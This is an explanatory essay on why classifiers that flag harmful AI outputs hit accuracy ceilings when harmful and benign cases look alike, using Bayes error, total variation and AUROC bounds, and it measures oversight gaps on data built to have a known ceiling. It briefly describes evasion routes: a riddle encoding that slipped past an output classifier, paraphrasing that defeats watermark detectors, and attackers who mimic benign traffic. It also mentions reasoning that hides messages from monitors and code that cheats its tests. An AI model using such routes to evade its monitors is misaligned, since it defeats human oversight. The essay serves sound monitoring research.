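# Accuracy limits of classifiers that flag harmful AI outputs when benign and harmful cases look alike

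## What a harm classifier reads and how its errors are counted

A harm classifier is a program that reads the exchange between a user and an AI system and flags cases it rates as harmful. Companies that run large language models use these classifiers because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not always work. The classifier may be a small purpose-built program, a probe on the model's internal activity, or a second language model with written instructions. *Monitor* here means any of these. When a monitor flags a case, the company may stop the answer, send the request to a weaker model, or ask a person to review the case.

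Some of a monitor's errors come from poor training, and others arise because a harmful case and a harmless one leave the same evidence. Suppose an online shop hires a security tester to look for weaknesses in its website. She gives a model part of the shop's source code with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". The model replies that the search box passes text unchecked into a database query, names the file and line, and explains what data an outsider could read by exploiting the flaw. The analysis leads to a repair. An intruder with a stolen copy of the code makes the same request, receives the same analysis word for word, and uses it to commit a theft. The request comes from OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which gives it as an example of how hard it can be to tell defensive work from preparation for an attack.

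*Look-alike cases* are a harmful and a harmless case with identical or nearly identical evidence. For example, an incident responder and an attacker can submit the same attack code, as Siddik notes in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), and a monitor that reads only that code has to treat them alike. This does not show how often such pairs occur in real traffic, since responders and attackers may make different requests in practice.

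Three questions follow. Do look-alike cases limit how accurate any monitor can be with the evidence it has, however well it is trained? (Statisticians call the lowest achievable error rate the Bayes error.) If so, how can anyone measure that limit? And does staged triage, in which a cheap monitor screens all traffic and passes suspicious or uncertain cases to a more expensive one, improve detection or only save money?

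### The observation

A monitor's *observation* is everything it receives about a case. The narrowest observation is the user's request alone. A monitor that reads only the request can act before the model answers, but it can't see the answer. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested monitors only on user requests, not on model outputs.

A monitor may instead read the output alone. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) paired a request classifier with a second classifier that reads the answer as it is generated. After each token (a word or a piece of one), the second classifier estimates whether the finished answer will be harmful. Their colleagues at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, later found a way around this output classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026)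 describes attackers who had the model answer in riddles, so that instructions for making hydrochloric acid became a text about drawing "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift". The output seems merely whimsical until it is read with the request, which sets up the riddle and shows that the text describes chemistry.

The remedy was an exchange classifier, which monitors the whole exchange and so reads each stretch of output together with the request. Paid attackers found 13 serious holes in the older pair of classifiers over 695,000 queries and 2 in the exchange classifier over 226,000, which is about half the rate. That comparison is uncertain because the second rate rests on only two holes. The exchange classifier was also a larger model than the earlier output classifier, so the improvement cannot all be credited to reading the whole exchange.

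Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of them and converts it into a score between 0 and 1, which requires almost no extra computation because the model has already produced the activations. OpenAI describes a monitoring system that runs activation classifiers on every token the model produces. A probe can pick up information about the request that is not apparent from the wording of the answer. It cannot distinguish the tester from the intruder, because their conversations are identical and the model computes the same activations for both.

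Evidence from outside the conversation would help there. *Magnet* (2026) describes a user who asks for a login form in one session and for code that sends email in another. Each session looks harmless, so a detector that scores sessions separately will pass both, although together they supply parts of a phishing kit. The same problem occurs within a single conversation, where, according to *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), every message can score below the threshold while the conversation as a whole gradually becomes unsafe. Account data can also include identity. Approved security professionals meet fewer blocks under a verification programme that Anthropic runs. If the shop's tester has such an account and the intruder does not, their cases no longer look alike.

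Each of these choices defines a different classification problem. Even when the traffic and the harm are the same, different pairs of cases look alike, so an accuracy limit for a classifier that monitors outputs may not apply to one that reads account histories. Error rates for classifiers that read different inputs can be compared only if both were measured on the same cases.

### What "harmful" refers to

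The harm label that a classifier's output is checked against has no single settled definition. Under one definition, harm is a property of the text. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) rates a request on parameters such as "Defensive Benefit", the extent to which fulfilling it could improve the defences of the user or the user's organisation. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) scores requests for a proof of concept (a demonstration that a software flaw is real) by how much work would remain to turn a minimal correct answer into an attack. A score of 1 means that the answer only shows the flaw can be reached, and a score of 4 means that it achieves the break-in or nearly does.

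Under this definition, the tester's analysis and the intruder's get the same label because they are the same text, which removes the difficulty in the shop example. But experts still disagree about the labels. Three security experts scored each proof of concept, and pairs of experts gave the same score only 52.5% of the time. They agreed on whether it was safe or risky 82.4% of the time. When a monitor is tested against such labels, some of its measured error will reflect disagreement among the experts.

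In a second sense, harm is the breach of a written policy. Some policies list kinds of content. The rules that Sharma and colleagues used to train their classifiers permit explaining high-school chemistry and restrict purifying certain chemicals, and a reader can apply them using the text alone. Other policies depend on facts outside the text. OpenAI prohibits "dual-use" cyber activity (work that can serve defence or attack) when it is done with malicious intent. In its account of the cyber safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic writes that legitimate penetration testing and exploit development differ from harmful cases in who does the work and under what authorisation. It expected to block both legitimate and harmful work until it had better ways to limit access to known good actors. Anthropic also tells users in its *Usage Policy* that being blocked does not by itself indicate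 a violation.

The third sense is consequence, meaning what someone later does with the output. Even a sure judgment of intent could be wrong about consequence. The intruder may find that the shop repaired the flaw last week, in which case he broke the rules but harmed nobody. The tester did nothing wrong, but a thief may steal her laptop with the report on it. Because the consequence comes after the flag, a monitor can at best observe evidence of how likely that consequence is.

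Researchers do not always say which meaning their labels carry, and that meaning affects the results. Mariaccia and colleagues drew their benchmark's harm categories from company policies, legislation and earlier research. Several of the twelve monitors tested flagged every harmful request about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but none flagged more than 47% of the harmful requests for expert advice. The monitors may have been weak on that category. It seems at least as likely that they and the people who labelled the requests applied different standards of harm, particularly since the general-purpose models among the monitors had only a simple prompt asking whether a request was harmful.

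### Counting errors when harm is rare

Most monitors produce a score and compare it with a *threshold*. In the notation of Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, an output y passes if its risk score S(y) is at most τ; above τ, the monitor flags it. Take 100,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. The share of all traffic that is harmful, here 1 in 1,000, is the *prevalence*. Suppose a monitor produces these counts:

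| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The *detection rate* (also called recall or the true-positive rate) is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The *false-alarm rate* (false-positive rate) is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 999 of 99,900, or 1%. *Precision* is the share of flags that fall on harmful cases, here 90 of 1,089, or 8.3%. About eleven in twelve flags are therefore false alarms, even though the monitor correctly leaves 99% of harmless cases unflagged.

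The monitor's plain accuracy, the share of all cases it gets right, is 98.99%. When harm is rare, plain accuracy mostly measures how rarely a monitor flags. A monitor that never flags anything would be useless, but its accuracy would be higher, at 99.9%, because it would be right about the 99,900 harmless exchanges and wrong about only the 100 harmful ones.

*Balanced accuracy* corrects this by averaging the detection rate with the share of harmless cases not flagged. The working monitor scores (90% + 99%)/2 = 94.5%, and the one that never flags scores (0% + 100%)/2 = 50%, no better than tossing a coin. Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on prevalence, which is both its attraction and its weakness. A monitor that catches 99% of harmful cases and flags 10% of harmless ones also scores 94.5%. On the traffic above, it would catch nine more harmful cases than the working monitor but raise 9,990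 false alarms, ten times as many, and its precision would be about 1%.

Precision, by contrast, moves with prevalence. With prevalence π, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f,

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

The first monitor's precision is 98.9% on a test set that is half harmful, but with the same two rates it falls to 8.3% when 1 in 1,000 cases is harmful. In tests by Mariaccia and colleagues, GPT-4, now an old model, flagged about 87% of harmful requests with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, those rates would also give a low precision, about 5.5%.

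A test's score also depends on which harmless cases it contains, because easy ones raise the average. Saebo and colleagues report "refusal quality", the rate of correct compliance plus the rate of correct refusal minus one, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. Their 1,290 test requests are split equally among security analysis (all counted as safe), proofs of concept (157 safe and 273 risky) and working exploits (all risky). A crude rule of complying with every analysis request and refusing everything else scores 0.733, a balanced accuracy of 87%, without distinguishing one proof of concept from another, which is the only hard part of the task. The model that came closest to the rule, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 0.724. The benchmark tests refusals of requests, but among the commercial models the provider's filters accounted for 99.5% of refusals, so the result is largely about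 monitors.

Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, or at best leaves one of them unchanged. Anthropic calls the resulting zone of blocked but probably harmless requests a "safety margin", and made it wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. Kumar and colleagues, who work for a company that sells such filters, propose that any reduction in missed harm must make a model less useful or usable. This is roughly right for a fixed set of scores, but better scoring, or giving the classifier more to read, could still improve both rates at once.

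Companies often set the threshold to meet a target false-alarm rate. Cunningham and colleagues tuned their exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. The 0.05% includes correct flags, so it is not quite a false-alarm rate. If harm is rare, the false-alarm rate can hardly be higher than 0.05%, but the detection rate could be anything.

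A false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per request or per user. If the rate is 1% per request and errors are independent, a user who sends 100 harmless requests has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, written for the GPT-5.3-Codex model, describes safety checks on whole accounts and a plan to move to checks on single requests in most cases. False-alarm rates from before and after such a change would measure different things.

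### AUROC

Unlike the measures so far, *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Suppose two harmful cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless cases score 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, which makes six pairs. The harmful case at 0.9 scores above all three harmless cases. The one at 0.4 scores above the case at 0.1, below the one at 0.6, and ties with the one at 0.4. The total is 4.5 out of 6, an AUROC of 0.75. A monitor that scores at random gets 0.5. Look-alike cases with identical observations always tie, because a fixed scoring rule has to give them the same score.

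A monitor can have a high AUROC and still be useless in practice. If 1% of harmless cases score higher than every harmful case, and the harmful cases score higher than all the rest, the AUROC is 0.99. But a company that can tolerate false alarms on only 0.5% of harmless cases would catch no harmful ones, because its threshold would have to be above all their scores.

A perfect score can also come from a flaw in the test. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* reports such a flaw in the labels its own study used for CoSafe, a set of 1,800 conversations. Every conversation labelled harmful had three user turns and every one labelled harmless had a single turn, so counting turns alone gives an AUROC of 1.0.

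## Why identical evidence forces errors

When harmful and harmless cases produce the same observation, no classifier can label them all correctly. The number of unavoidable errors depends on how often each kind produces that observation.

Suppose a model has written 1,000 outputs, 500 for users who meant to do harm with them and 500 for users who did not. Of the harmful outputs, 300 are plainly harmful, such as emails that impersonate a bank to collect passwords. Of the harmless ones, 300 are plainly harmless, such as recipes. The other 400 are analyses of security flaws like the one in the shop example. Intruders received 200 and testers received 200, and the monitor observes nothing that distinguishes the two groups.

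### Bayes error

For a given observation, let η (the Greek letter eta) be the probability that the case is harmful. A monitor that flags the case is wrong with probability 1 − η, and one that lets it through is wrong with probability η. The best policy is to make the less likely mistake, so the chance of error is at least min(η, 1 − η), the smaller of the two numbers. The Bayes error is the average of that minimum over all traffic:

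Bayes error = average of min(η, 1 − η).

Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, whose main subject is how to estimate this quantity, define it as the lowest error rate over all possible classifiers and cite a 1968 paper by Cover for the formula. In the example it comes to 200 errors in 1,000, or 20%:

| What the monitor observes | Harmful | Harmless | η | Fewest errors |
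|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plainly harmful output | 300 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flaw analysis | 200 | 200 | 0.5 | 200 |
| Plainly harmless output | 0 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

The monitor makes about 200 errors however it handles the flaw analyses. If it flags them all, it raises 200 false alarms, and if it lets them all through, it misses 200 harmful outputs. Tossing a coin for each gives about 100 of each error.

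The formula assumes η is known exactly. A real monitor has only an estimate of η from its training, so its error rate will normally be higher than the Bayes error.

### Ceilings on balanced accuracy and detection

Balanced accuracy and the detection rate have ceilings too, and both depend on how far the distributions of harmful and harmless cases differ. Let P₁(x) be the share of harmful cases that have observation x, and P₀(x) the share of harmless cases that have it. The total variation distance between them is

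TV = ½ × the sum over all x of |P₁(x) − P₀(x)|.

In the example, the harmful outputs are 60% plainly harmful, 40% flaw analyses and 0% plainly harmless. The harmless outputs are 0%, 40% and 60% in the same categories. The absolute differences are 0.6, 0 and 0.6, so TV is half their sum, or 0.6.

TV is also the largest value of P₁(A) − P₀(A) over all sets A of observations, and this second definition makes the proofs short. The difference is largest when A contains every observation that is more common among harmful cases than among harmless ones. Here those observations are the plainly harmful outputs, so the difference is 60% − 0% = 0.6. The two definitions agree because each distribution adds up to 1, so the excess of P₁ over P₀ on A equals its shortfall elsewhere.

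Any monitor that gives yes-or-no verdicts amounts to a set A of observations that it flags. Its detection rate d is P₁(A) and its false-alarm rate f is P₀(A). The difference between them therefore cannot exceed TV, which gives

d ≤ f + TV.

Balanced accuracy is ½(d + 1 − f), or ½ + ½(d − f), so

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + TV/2.

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) gives essentially this proof and extends it to monitors that make some decisions at random. Such a monitor is a mixture of fixed monitors, so its balanced accuracy is an average of theirs and cannot exceed the ceiling either. A monitor reaches the ceiling, 80% in the example, if it flags exactly the observations that are more common among harmful cases than among benign ones.

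Schnell (2026) reaches the same limit in *Who Wrote This?* by adding up errors. When the two classes are equally common, the smallest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), which here is 20%, the Bayes error in the table. The quantity 1 − TV is the overlap between the distributions, so the error can be zero only if every observation that can occur in a harmful case is impossible in a harmless one.

The detection bound limits how many harmful outputs a monitor can catch when a company allows few false alarms. In the example, a monitor with no false alarms catches at most 60% of harmful outputs. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the refusal rate for which Cunningham and colleagues tuned their exchange classifier, the limit is 60.1%. Each further percentage point of detection requires at least one more percentage point of false alarms, so detecting 90% of harmful outputs means flagging at least 30%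 of harmless ones.

The same inequality gives the minimum separation needed to meet a target. A company that wants to catch 90% of harmful outputs with false alarms on 1% of harmless ones needs a TV of at least 0.89, which means an overlap of at most 11%. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about detectors of AI-written text.

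### The ceiling on AUROC

Sadasivan and colleagues also derived a ceiling for AUROC. As a company lowers its threshold, the monitor moves through a series of false-alarm and detection rates. Plotted with f along the horizontal axis and d up the vertical one, they form a curve, and AUROC is the area beneath it. The curve can never rise above the line d = f + TV. Within a square of side 1, the region above that line is a right-angled triangle whose two shorter sides have length 1 − TV. The area left for the curve is therefore

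AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = ½ + TV − TV²/2.

With a TV of 0.6 this gives 0.92, and counting pairs gives the same answer. Plainly harmful outputs, 60% of the harmful class, can score above every harmless output. Harmful flaw analyses, the other 40%, can score above the 60% of harmless outputs that are plainly harmless, and they tie with the rest. Each tie counts as half, so the total is 0.6 + 0.4 × (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.92.

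The monitor's AUROC of 0.92 looks respectable even though it cannot tell any intruder from any tester, because plain cases account for most of the pairs used to compute AUROC, and the monitor ranks all of those pairs correctly.

These bounds hold for any two distributions, but even the best monitor may fall well short of them. Suppose the observation were cruder, so that the monitor could recognise the 300 plainly harmless outputs but not separate the plainly harmful ones from the flaw analyses. It could not tell the remaining 700 outputs apart, of which 500 are harmful and 200 harmless. Flagging all 700 catches every harmful output with a false-alarm rate of 40%, so balanced accuracy can still reach 80% and TV is still 0.6. But a company that accepts false alarms on only 1% of harmless outputs can flag just 2.5% of the 700, picked at random, and will catch 2.5% of the harmful outputs. The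 bound d ≤ f + TV would have allowed 61%.

The best AUROC in this cruder version is 0.80, not 0.92. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) write in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the best detector attains the AUROC bound for any two distributions, but the cruder version is a counterexample. Sadasivan and colleagues make the weaker claim that, for a given distribution of human text, one can construct a distribution of AI text for which the bound is exact. A company that knows only TV could therefore be far too optimistic about detection at the low false-alarm rates it can tolerate.

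### The same overlap when harm is rare

Half of the outputs in the example are harmful, which is unrealistic. Suppose instead that 1,000 outputs in a million are harmful, with the same proportions within each class. The harmful class then contains 600 plainly harmful outputs and 400 flaw analyses, and the harmless class contains 599,400 plainly harmless outputs and 399,600 flaw analyses. TV does not depend on class sizes, so it is still 0.6, and the ceilings on balanced accuracy and AUROC are still 80% and 0.92.

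The Bayes error changes a great deal because only 400 of the 400,000 flaw analyses are now harmful, which makes η for a flaw analysis 0.001 instead of 0.5. The monitor with the fewest errors lets every flaw analysis through. It makes 400 mistakes in a million, an accuracy of 99.96%, but misses 40% of the harm. A monitor that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate, only 0.06 percentage points below the highest accuracy possible.

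To catch the 400 harmful outputs, the monitor would have to flag the 399,600 harmless analyses as well. Precision would drop from 100% to about 0.25%, and accuracy to about 60%. Flagging a random 1% of the flaw analyses would catch about 4 harmful outputs and raise about 3,996 false alarms.

Whether to flag flaw analyses depends on how bad the harm would be. The Bayes error counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which few companies would accept for, say, weapons. There are 999 harmless analyses for every harmful one, so flagging flaw analyses makes sense once a single miss is worse than 999 false alarms. Giving misses more weight may change which policy a company chooses, but it doesn't change which combinations of detection and false alarms are possible.

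### More computing power or more evidence

A larger model, or one that reasons at length about each case, cannot separate the 400 flaw analyses if it has only the same observation to work from. This follows from the *data-processing inequality*, which applies to any procedure T that turns an observation into something else, such as a score, a summary or ten pages of reasoning. TV between T's results for harmful cases and its results for harmless cases is no greater than TV between the original observations.

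Suppose a monitor flags a case whenever T produces a result in some set B. This is the same as flagging every observation that T maps into B. The TV bound applies to any set of observations, so the monitor's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the original TV. The bound still holds if T includes random steps, provided the randomness is independent of whether the case is harmful.

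The inequality also applies to many more expensive monitors, such as ten language models voting on each output or a second model checking the first one's reasoning. Voting can cancel out careless mistakes on the plainly harmful outputs, which brings the monitor closer to 80%. On the flaw analyses, the votes have the same distribution for intruders as for testers, so counting them doesn't help tell the two groups apart.

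The ceiling takes η as given, so it already assumes a monitor with perfect knowledge of what the observation means. A larger model may get nearer to that ceiling, for example by recognising a dangerous chemical under an obscure name that a smaller model would miss. Schnell writes that better algorithms can come closer to the best decision rule but cannot recover information missing from the observation. If the larger model can look up the account or search for the company that owns the code, it gains information about this particular user, so it has a new observation and the old ceiling no longer applies.

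Suppose the monitor in the 1,000-output example can also check whether each account belongs to a verified security professional. Verified accounts produce 150 of the 200 harmless flaw analyses and 10 of the 200 harmful ones, perhaps because some accounts were stolen. Among flaw analyses, the best rule now flags only those from unverified accounts. It makes 50 false alarms and misses 10 harmful outputs, for a total of 60 errors instead of 200. TV rises from 0.6 to 0.88 and the ceiling on balanced accuracy rises from 80% to 94%, with no change to the model that processes the text.

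Schnell notes that extra evidence can never lower the best achievable accuracy, since a classifier doesn't have to use it, but it doesn't always raise it. For example, if intruders and testers work the same hours, adding the time of day leaves the maximum at 80%.

A monitor could also seek new evidence. Schnell contrasts a detector that reads a finished text with the interrogator in Alan Turing's imitation game, who questions an unseen respondent and can choose each question based on the previous answer. The best line of questioning maximizes the total variation distance (TV) between the two possible transcripts. An assistant could likewise ask a user, "Whose code is this?" If the tester and the intruder both reply that the code is theirs, the exchange lengthens the transcript without changing TV.

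### No two texts are the same

The example assumes 400 outputs that cannot be told apart. An obvious objection is that long texts almost never repeat word for word. If all 1,000 outputs are different, a table that lists each text with its label would classify them without error, so there would be no look-alike cases and no limit on accuracy.

Such a table would not help classify output number 1,001. Accuracy on new cases depends on how likely harmful and harmless users are to receive a given text, whether or not anyone has received it before. If the tester and the intruder send the same request, the model may well phrase its two answers differently, because it picks its words partly at random. Each version was equally likely to go to either person, so the differences can't be used to tell who asked. The two distributions are identical and the TV between them is 0, even if no answer ever occurs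 twice. The limit concerns distributions, and "look-alike" means observations that are about as likely in harmful cases as in harmless ones.

On this reading, even small differences between harmful and benign cases lower the minimum error. Suppose that 120 of the 200 flaw analyses given to intruders include a working demonstration, compared with 80 of the 200 given to testers. The best rule flags the analyses with a demonstration, so it misses 80 harmful analyses and wrongly flags 80 benign ones. The Bayes error falls from 20% to 16%, and the ceiling on balanced accuracy rises to 84%. A monitor must be able to detect such a difference to benefit from it.

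One can also conclude too much from a single pair. Xu studies monitors that look for leaks of one customer's data to another, and points out that any single record could have come from a system that leaks or from one that doesn't. This logical possibility does not imply that TV is 0, because one of the systems may produce such records far more often. Similarly, the tester and the intruder in the shop example prove that no monitor of the exchange alone can be perfect, but they do not show whether the ceiling is 80% or 99.99%. Finding the ceiling requires knowing how common such cases are, and Xu could test monitors against a known ceiling only by building artificial data with a chosen TV.

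A more technical version of the objection came up in the dispute over AI-written text. Language models choose their words with a pseudorandom number generator, a program whose output looks random but is fully determined by a starting number called the seed. According to Sadasivan and colleagues, Kirchenbauer and colleagues argued that a model can therefore produce only certain texts, which a person is extremely unlikely to write. In that case TV between human and AI text is close to 1 and the AUROC bound excludes nothing. Sadasivan and colleagues accepted that a near-perfect detector exists in theory, but replied that it could not run in a reasonable time without the seed. They proved that the original bound still holds for practical detectors, apart from a negligible correction.

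The objection is much weaker for harm monitors. The same model, using the same kind of generator, writes the answers for both testers and intruders. Its seeds would help a monitor tell the two groups apart only if they differed systematically between them, and there is no obvious reason why they should.

The limit also depends on whose outputs are in the distributions being compared. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, considers a university that doesn't know how each of its students writes. Suppose 10% of honest students write so much like an AI system that the total variation distance (TV) between their essays and the system's is at most 0.05. By the detection bound, a detector that catches 80% of AI-written essays must flag at least 75% of those students' honest essays. That is at least 7.5% of all honest essays, even if the detector flags no other students'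 honest work. If the university instead limits the false-alarm rate to 1% for every student, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI-written essays. Garland chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Security testers are in the same position as those students. In the example, a classifier that catches every harmful output also flags 40% of all harmless outputs. That average doesn't show how unevenly the errors are distributed, since the classifier flags all of the testers' flaw analyses and none of the recipes that other users asked for.

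### Repeated samples from one source

Sadasivan and colleagues argued from their theorem that as language models get better at imitating people, the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text will shrink, and even the best detector's accuracy will approach chance. Their labels were "AI" and "human", but the algebra is the same for a harm monitor that labels outputs "harmful" and "harmless".

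Their evidence that TV shrinks is suggestive at most. There are too many possible texts to measure TV directly, so they sorted all tokens into five groups and replaced each token with its group's label. They compared label sequences from web text with those from four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Estimated TV was smaller for larger models. But by the data-processing inequality, replacing tokens with group labels cannot increase TV and may reduce it. TV between the full texts may therefore be much larger than TV between the labels, and it may shrink at a different rate or not at all.

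They also attacked detectors by having another model paraphrase AI-written passages several times. This cut the detection rate of a detector that looks for a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words) from 99.3% to 9.7%, with the false-alarm rate held at 1%. The attack is a serious problem for anyone who relies on that detector, but it is weaker evidence about the limit on detector accuracy because, as Garland warns, one classifier's failure may only mean that it is a poor classifier. Schnell describes a study in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. In another study, detectors built specifically for graduate-admission test essays separated human from ChatGPT writing almost perfectly. The two studies used different essays, so the second doesn't refute the first, but it shows how little can be inferred from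 a general-purpose detector's bad result.

Chakraborty and colleagues replied differently, granting that TV may be small. A detector often has more than one sample from the same source, such as hundreds of posts from one social-media account. If the samples are independent and TV for a single sample is above 0, however small, then TV between sets of samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as the sets grow. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the dispute, agrees with them and calls the impossibility result pessimistic because it leaves out the number and length of the texts.

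In the 1,000-output example, suppose each account is either wholly harmful or wholly harmless, and its outputs are independent draws from the proportions given above. A single plainly harmful or plainly harmless output then reveals the account's type. The account stays ambiguous only if all its outputs are flaw analyses, which has probability 0.4ⁿ for n outputs. The TV between harmful and harmless accounts is therefore 1 − 0.4ⁿ. After five outputs it is about 0.99, which limits balanced accuracy for accounts to 99.5%.

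A monitor needs many more outputs when no single output is decisive. If a phrase appears in 55% of harmful outputs and 45% of harmless ones, TV is 0.1, and the monitor needs about 270 independent outputs to reach a balanced accuracy of 95%. If the shares are 50.5% and 49.5%, it needs about 27,000. This fits the rule derived by Chakraborty and colleagues that the number of samples needed is of order 1/δ² when TV is δ. Xu gives the same order for distinguishing two systems whose responses differ only slightly.

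In one experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues gave a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one, and AUROC rose from 73% to 97%. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a second independent passage would raise AUROC from 73% to only about 81%, which suggests that something besides the extra passage contributed.

Sadasivan and colleagues answered that real samples are seldom independent or plentiful. Sentences in one document tend to resemble each other, and a teacher can hardly ask a student to write the same assignment many times. Chakraborty and colleagues have a version of their result for dependent samples, in which the number required grows with the strength of the dependence. Schnell sees no contradiction between the two camps, since one studies what happens as the distributions move together and the other studies how much evidence is needed to exploit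 the remaining separation. That seems right mathematically, but the camps still disagree about which situation detectors are usually in.

Companies can keep account histories, which gives a harm monitor some advantages. But an account is rarely all harmful or all harmless, and an intruder may ask for recipes too. The evidence may also arrive too late, because if it takes five outputs to identify an intruder, he has already received the first four, and he may have needed only one flaw analysis.

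An intruder can also choose what to request. In the example, harmless users receive 60% plainly harmless outputs and 40% flaw analyses. If the intruder requests recipes and flaw analyses at random in those proportions, his outputs have the same distribution as theirs. The total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions is then 0, whether the classifier is given one output or ten thousand.

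## Separating unavoidable errors from avoidable ones

A monitor with a balanced accuracy of 65% may be as good as its evidence allows, or it may be failing to use most of that evidence. To tell these cases apart, Xu subtracts the monitor's balanced accuracy from the ceiling of ½ + TV/2 and calls the result the *oversight gap*. A monitor that scores 50% when TV is 0 has no gap, because no monitor could do better. If TV is 0.5, the ceiling is 75%, and a monitor with the same score has a gap of 25 percentage points.

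### Three sources of error

A gap can arise because the monitor lacks some piece of knowledge or because it fails to use what it has. To separate these, Xu considers a whole class of monitors, for example all those with only a general idea of what an address or a blood type looks like. Let TV_H be the largest difference P₁(A) − P₀(A) over the sets of observations that monitors in the class are able to flag. It cannot exceed TV, which is the largest difference over all sets. Writing BA for balanced accuracy, a monitor's error divides into

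1 − BA = (½ − TV/2) + ½(TV − TV_H) + (½ + TV_H/2 − BA).

The first term is the error that no monitor can avoid. The second is the error that occurs because this class of monitor lacks certain knowledge. The third is the error that occurs because the monitor did not use evidence it could have used.

In the 1,000-output example, TV is 0.6. Suppose that 100 of the 300 plainly harmful outputs name dangerous chemicals only by obscure trade names, and that every monitor in the class mistakes them for recipes. At best, a monitor in the class can flag the other 200, which are 40% of the harmful outputs, without raising any false alarms, so TV_H is 0.4. Suppose also that one monitor in the class flags only 150 of those 200, also without false alarms. Its detection rate is 30% and its balanced accuracy is 65%. Of the 35 percentage points of error, 20 are unavoidable, 10 come from missing knowledge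 and 5 come from unused evidence. A list of trade names would remove the 10 points and more careful reading would remove the 5, but only new evidence about the users could reduce the 20.

The choice of monitor class determines whether an avoidable error counts as missing knowledge or unused evidence, but it doesn't change the unavoidable error. If the class included monitors that have the list of trade names, the same 10 points would count as unused evidence. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) similarly defines information relative to a permitted family of models, as the improvement in prediction that the family can get from the data.

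Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, divide avoidable error differently. Their monitors read the reasoning a model writes before its answer and predict whether the answer will have some property, such as containing code that cheats its tests. A monitor can err in predicting the answer from the reasoning, which they call the information gap, or in judging the answer, which they call elicitation error. They expect elicitation error to be the larger of the two in current models, which have little ability to hide messages in their reasoning. They support this with examples of published failures but don't measure the two errors separately.

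### Data leaks with a known ceiling

Measuring the oversight gap requires artificial data because nobody knows the total variation distance (TV) for real traffic. *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (2021) generated artificial images by applying a reversible transformation to samples from Gaussian distributions. Because the transformation is reversible, the images have the same Bayes error as the Gaussian samples, and that error can be computed. Some image classifiers came very close to it.

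Xu built a comparable test for monitors that look for data leaks. A user of a service with many customers asks for a personal record, such as a delivery address, and the assistant states one. The monitor reads the request and response and must decide whether the record is the user's own or another customer's. The test covers 40 kinds of record, each with four interchangeable values. For each case, a program draws two of the four values and tosses a coin to decide which belongs to the user. A clean response states the user's value, and a leaking response states the other customer's. The coin toss makes every value equally likely in both kinds of response, so TV is exactly 0.

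To raise TV, the program takes some of the leaked values from a different kind of record, which produces responses like "your delivery address is O+". No clean response looks like that, so if a share λ of the leaks are of this type, TV is exactly λ.

Nine language models acted as monitors, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. At a total variation distance (TV) of 0, all nine scored about 50%, which is the best possible result. At a TV of 1, a 20-line program that checks whether the value is on the list for the requested kind of record scores 100%, but the language models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%.

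A control test shows what missing knowledge looks like. Here the leaked value was always one particular value of the right kind, which clean responses never stated. TV is again 1, but general knowledge about addresses does not reveal which address is the telltale one. The three tests divide the error as follows, in percentage points:

| Leaked value | TV | Mean balanced accuracy | Unavoidable | Missing knowledge | Unused evidence |
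|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Right kind, chosen at random | 0 | about 50% | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Right kind, always the same one | 1 | 49.8% | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Wrong kind | 1 | 60.9% | 0 | 0 | 39 |

A monitor trained on labelled cases from the control test would soon learn the address that distinguishes harmful cases from benign ones. The 50 points of error on that test are therefore also avoidable, though by training rather than better instructions.

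Better instructions helped with values of the wrong kind. Xu told seven of the models to check whether the stated value was the kind the field requested, and to block the response if it wasn't. Their average accuracy rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the gap to 100%. The remaining 16 points are still unexplained. With a TV of 0, the same instruction left the models at chance (50.3% before, 49.2% after). An improvement there would have meant that the cases contained an unintended clue.

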